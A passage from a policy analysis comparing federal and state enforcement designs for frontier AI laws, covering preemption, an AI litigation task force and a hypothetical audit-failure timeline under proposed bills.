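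If the US attorney general sued a developer over a violation, no state could start a case against it over the same violation, and any state case already under way would stop. The state could resume its case only if a court dismissed the federal case without a binding decision on the merits.

The July bill reverses the situation in *Harmon*, where a state settlement in Missouri blocked a federal case. Under the bill, a federal case could block cases by all fifty states. This prevents a developer from having to defend the same conduct in several courts, but a weak federal settlement could end a strong state case. The citizen-suit rule in the Clean Water Act at least requires the government to pursue its case diligently, and the July bill has no such condition. Adding one would let a state return to court if the federal case stalled or ended in a token fine.

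### A federal ceiling or a federal floor

The same bill had a preemption clause that would have stopped states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in the areas the bill covered. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan wrote that the clause was aimed at the California, New York and Illinois laws. The word "new" could have caused a dispute, since California's duties took effect before the bill existed. States could still have passed laws to protect children.

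Representative Scott Peters, a co-sponsor, praised clear national standards over a "fifty-state patchwork" in the announcement from the Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quotes Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a group critical of large technology companies, as saying that the June draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling". That draft's preemption would have ended after three years, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, but the July clause had no end date.

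A ceiling is most dangerous when federal enforcement is weak. If Congress set a good standard but left the Commerce Department without staff, attorneys general who had opted in could still sue under the federal standard, but no state could add a rule to cover a danger the standard had missed. In November, Trahan's revision dropped the ceiling, so stronger state laws would survive alongside the new federal regulator. Each level of government could make up for some of the other's failures, but developers would have to file duplicate reports.

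### Federal power against stricter states

EPA's tools are for states that do too little, but in AI policy the White House has also used federal power against states that it thinks do too much. In November 2025, President Trump called for one federal standard in place of fifty state systems, and an executive order followed a month later (Jung, 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*).

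The order told the attorney general to create an AI Litigation Task Force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws. According to Ropes & Gray's *Examining the Landscape and Limitations of the Federal Push to Override State* (2026), the task force can argue that a state law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, conflicts with existing federal law or is otherwise unlawful. The Commerce Department must also publish a review of state laws it considers "onerous". To discourage state regulation, the order makes some federal broadband money conditional on the results of that review.

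An executive order can't cancel a state law, so the task force has to persuade a court. Its argument about interstate commerce became harder to win in 2023, when the Supreme Court upheld a California ban on selling pork from pigs kept in very small pens, although nearly all the farms were in other states. Illinois's audit law likewise applies to companies elsewhere and does not favor local ones. The argument that a state law conflicts with federal law is also weak because Congress has passed no law on frontier AI. Jung, of the think tank TechFreedom, concludes that preemption will need a bipartisan compromise in Congress.

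A lawsuit could still have an effect before anyone wins. A small state office may hesitate to enforce a law it is also defending in court, and a developer may put off hiring an auditor. If a court blocked the Illinois law before Congress passed a bill, no government would require audits.

### An adverse audit that a state ignores

Suppose that in 2029 an auditor finds that a very large developer skipped half of the cyberattack tests it had promised and that its newest model has inadequate safeguards. The Illinois attorney general receives the report and does nothing. The outcome then depends on the federal design in force.

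Without a federal law, the company would publish a redacted report within 30 days. California and New York could sue if the skipped tests also broke their laws, but no federal agency would have a duty to respond.

A system modeled on the Clean Water Act would let the federal agency intervene. If the agency read the report on day 30 and notified Illinois, the state would have until day 60 to begin enforcement. If it did not, the agency could issue its own order or sue. If Illinois avoided this by accepting a $5,000 settlement on day 59, the company would argue, as Harmon did, that the matter was closed.

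Under the July FRONTIER Act, the Illinois audit law would no longer apply, and an IVO would report to the federal government directly. If Illinois had opted in, its attorney general and several other officials could act. The table assumes that the Secretary takes four days to respond to a referral and that the developer and the department then use all the time the bill allows.

| Day | Inadequate safeguards, no imminent danger | Imminent catastrophic risk |
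|---|---|---|
| 0 | IVO reports to the department and the developer | IVO reaches its conclusion |
| 3 | | IVO must have told the Secretary |
| 7 | | Secretary issues a provisional order |
| 14 | Developer tells the IVO what it will do | |
| 17 | | Last day to ask for a hearing |
| 21 | IVO gives its opinion of the developer's plan | |
| 30 | Developer reports to the department and publishes a summary | |
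| 47 | | Secretary must have decided after the hearing |
| 52 | | Provisional order ends unless a final order replaces it |
| 142 | | Final order ends unless renewed |

The measures in the right-hand column could stop the model within a week, with or without Illinois, while those in the left-hand column mostly produce documents. The bill would fine a developer for failing to file its response, and the skipped tests would probably break its duty to follow its own safety plan. But the bill sets no penalty for responding that the company will leave the weak safeguards as they are. The department could write rules on when a developer must make corrections, but otherwise the next step up is an emergency order, which requires an imminent catastrophe. EPA's most useful tools fall between requiring documents and issuing emergency orders.

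Under the November revision, both the Illinois law and the federal regulator would remain. The regulator could block the model even if Illinois did nothing, and Illinois could still act if the regulator refused to. The revision's deadlines will depend on its full text. The MONITOR Act would rely less on action after an audit, because a developer would need federal approval before releasing an advanced model.

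Congress could add a version of the watch list to whichever design it chooses. The regulator would publish the name of any developer whose audit had found a serious failure more than 60 days earlier, a general description of the failure, and any action that a state or federal official had taken. With five developers, the list would rarely have more than a few entries, and one clerk could keep it up to date. In this example, the developer's name would appear on day 61, with no action listed for Illinois.
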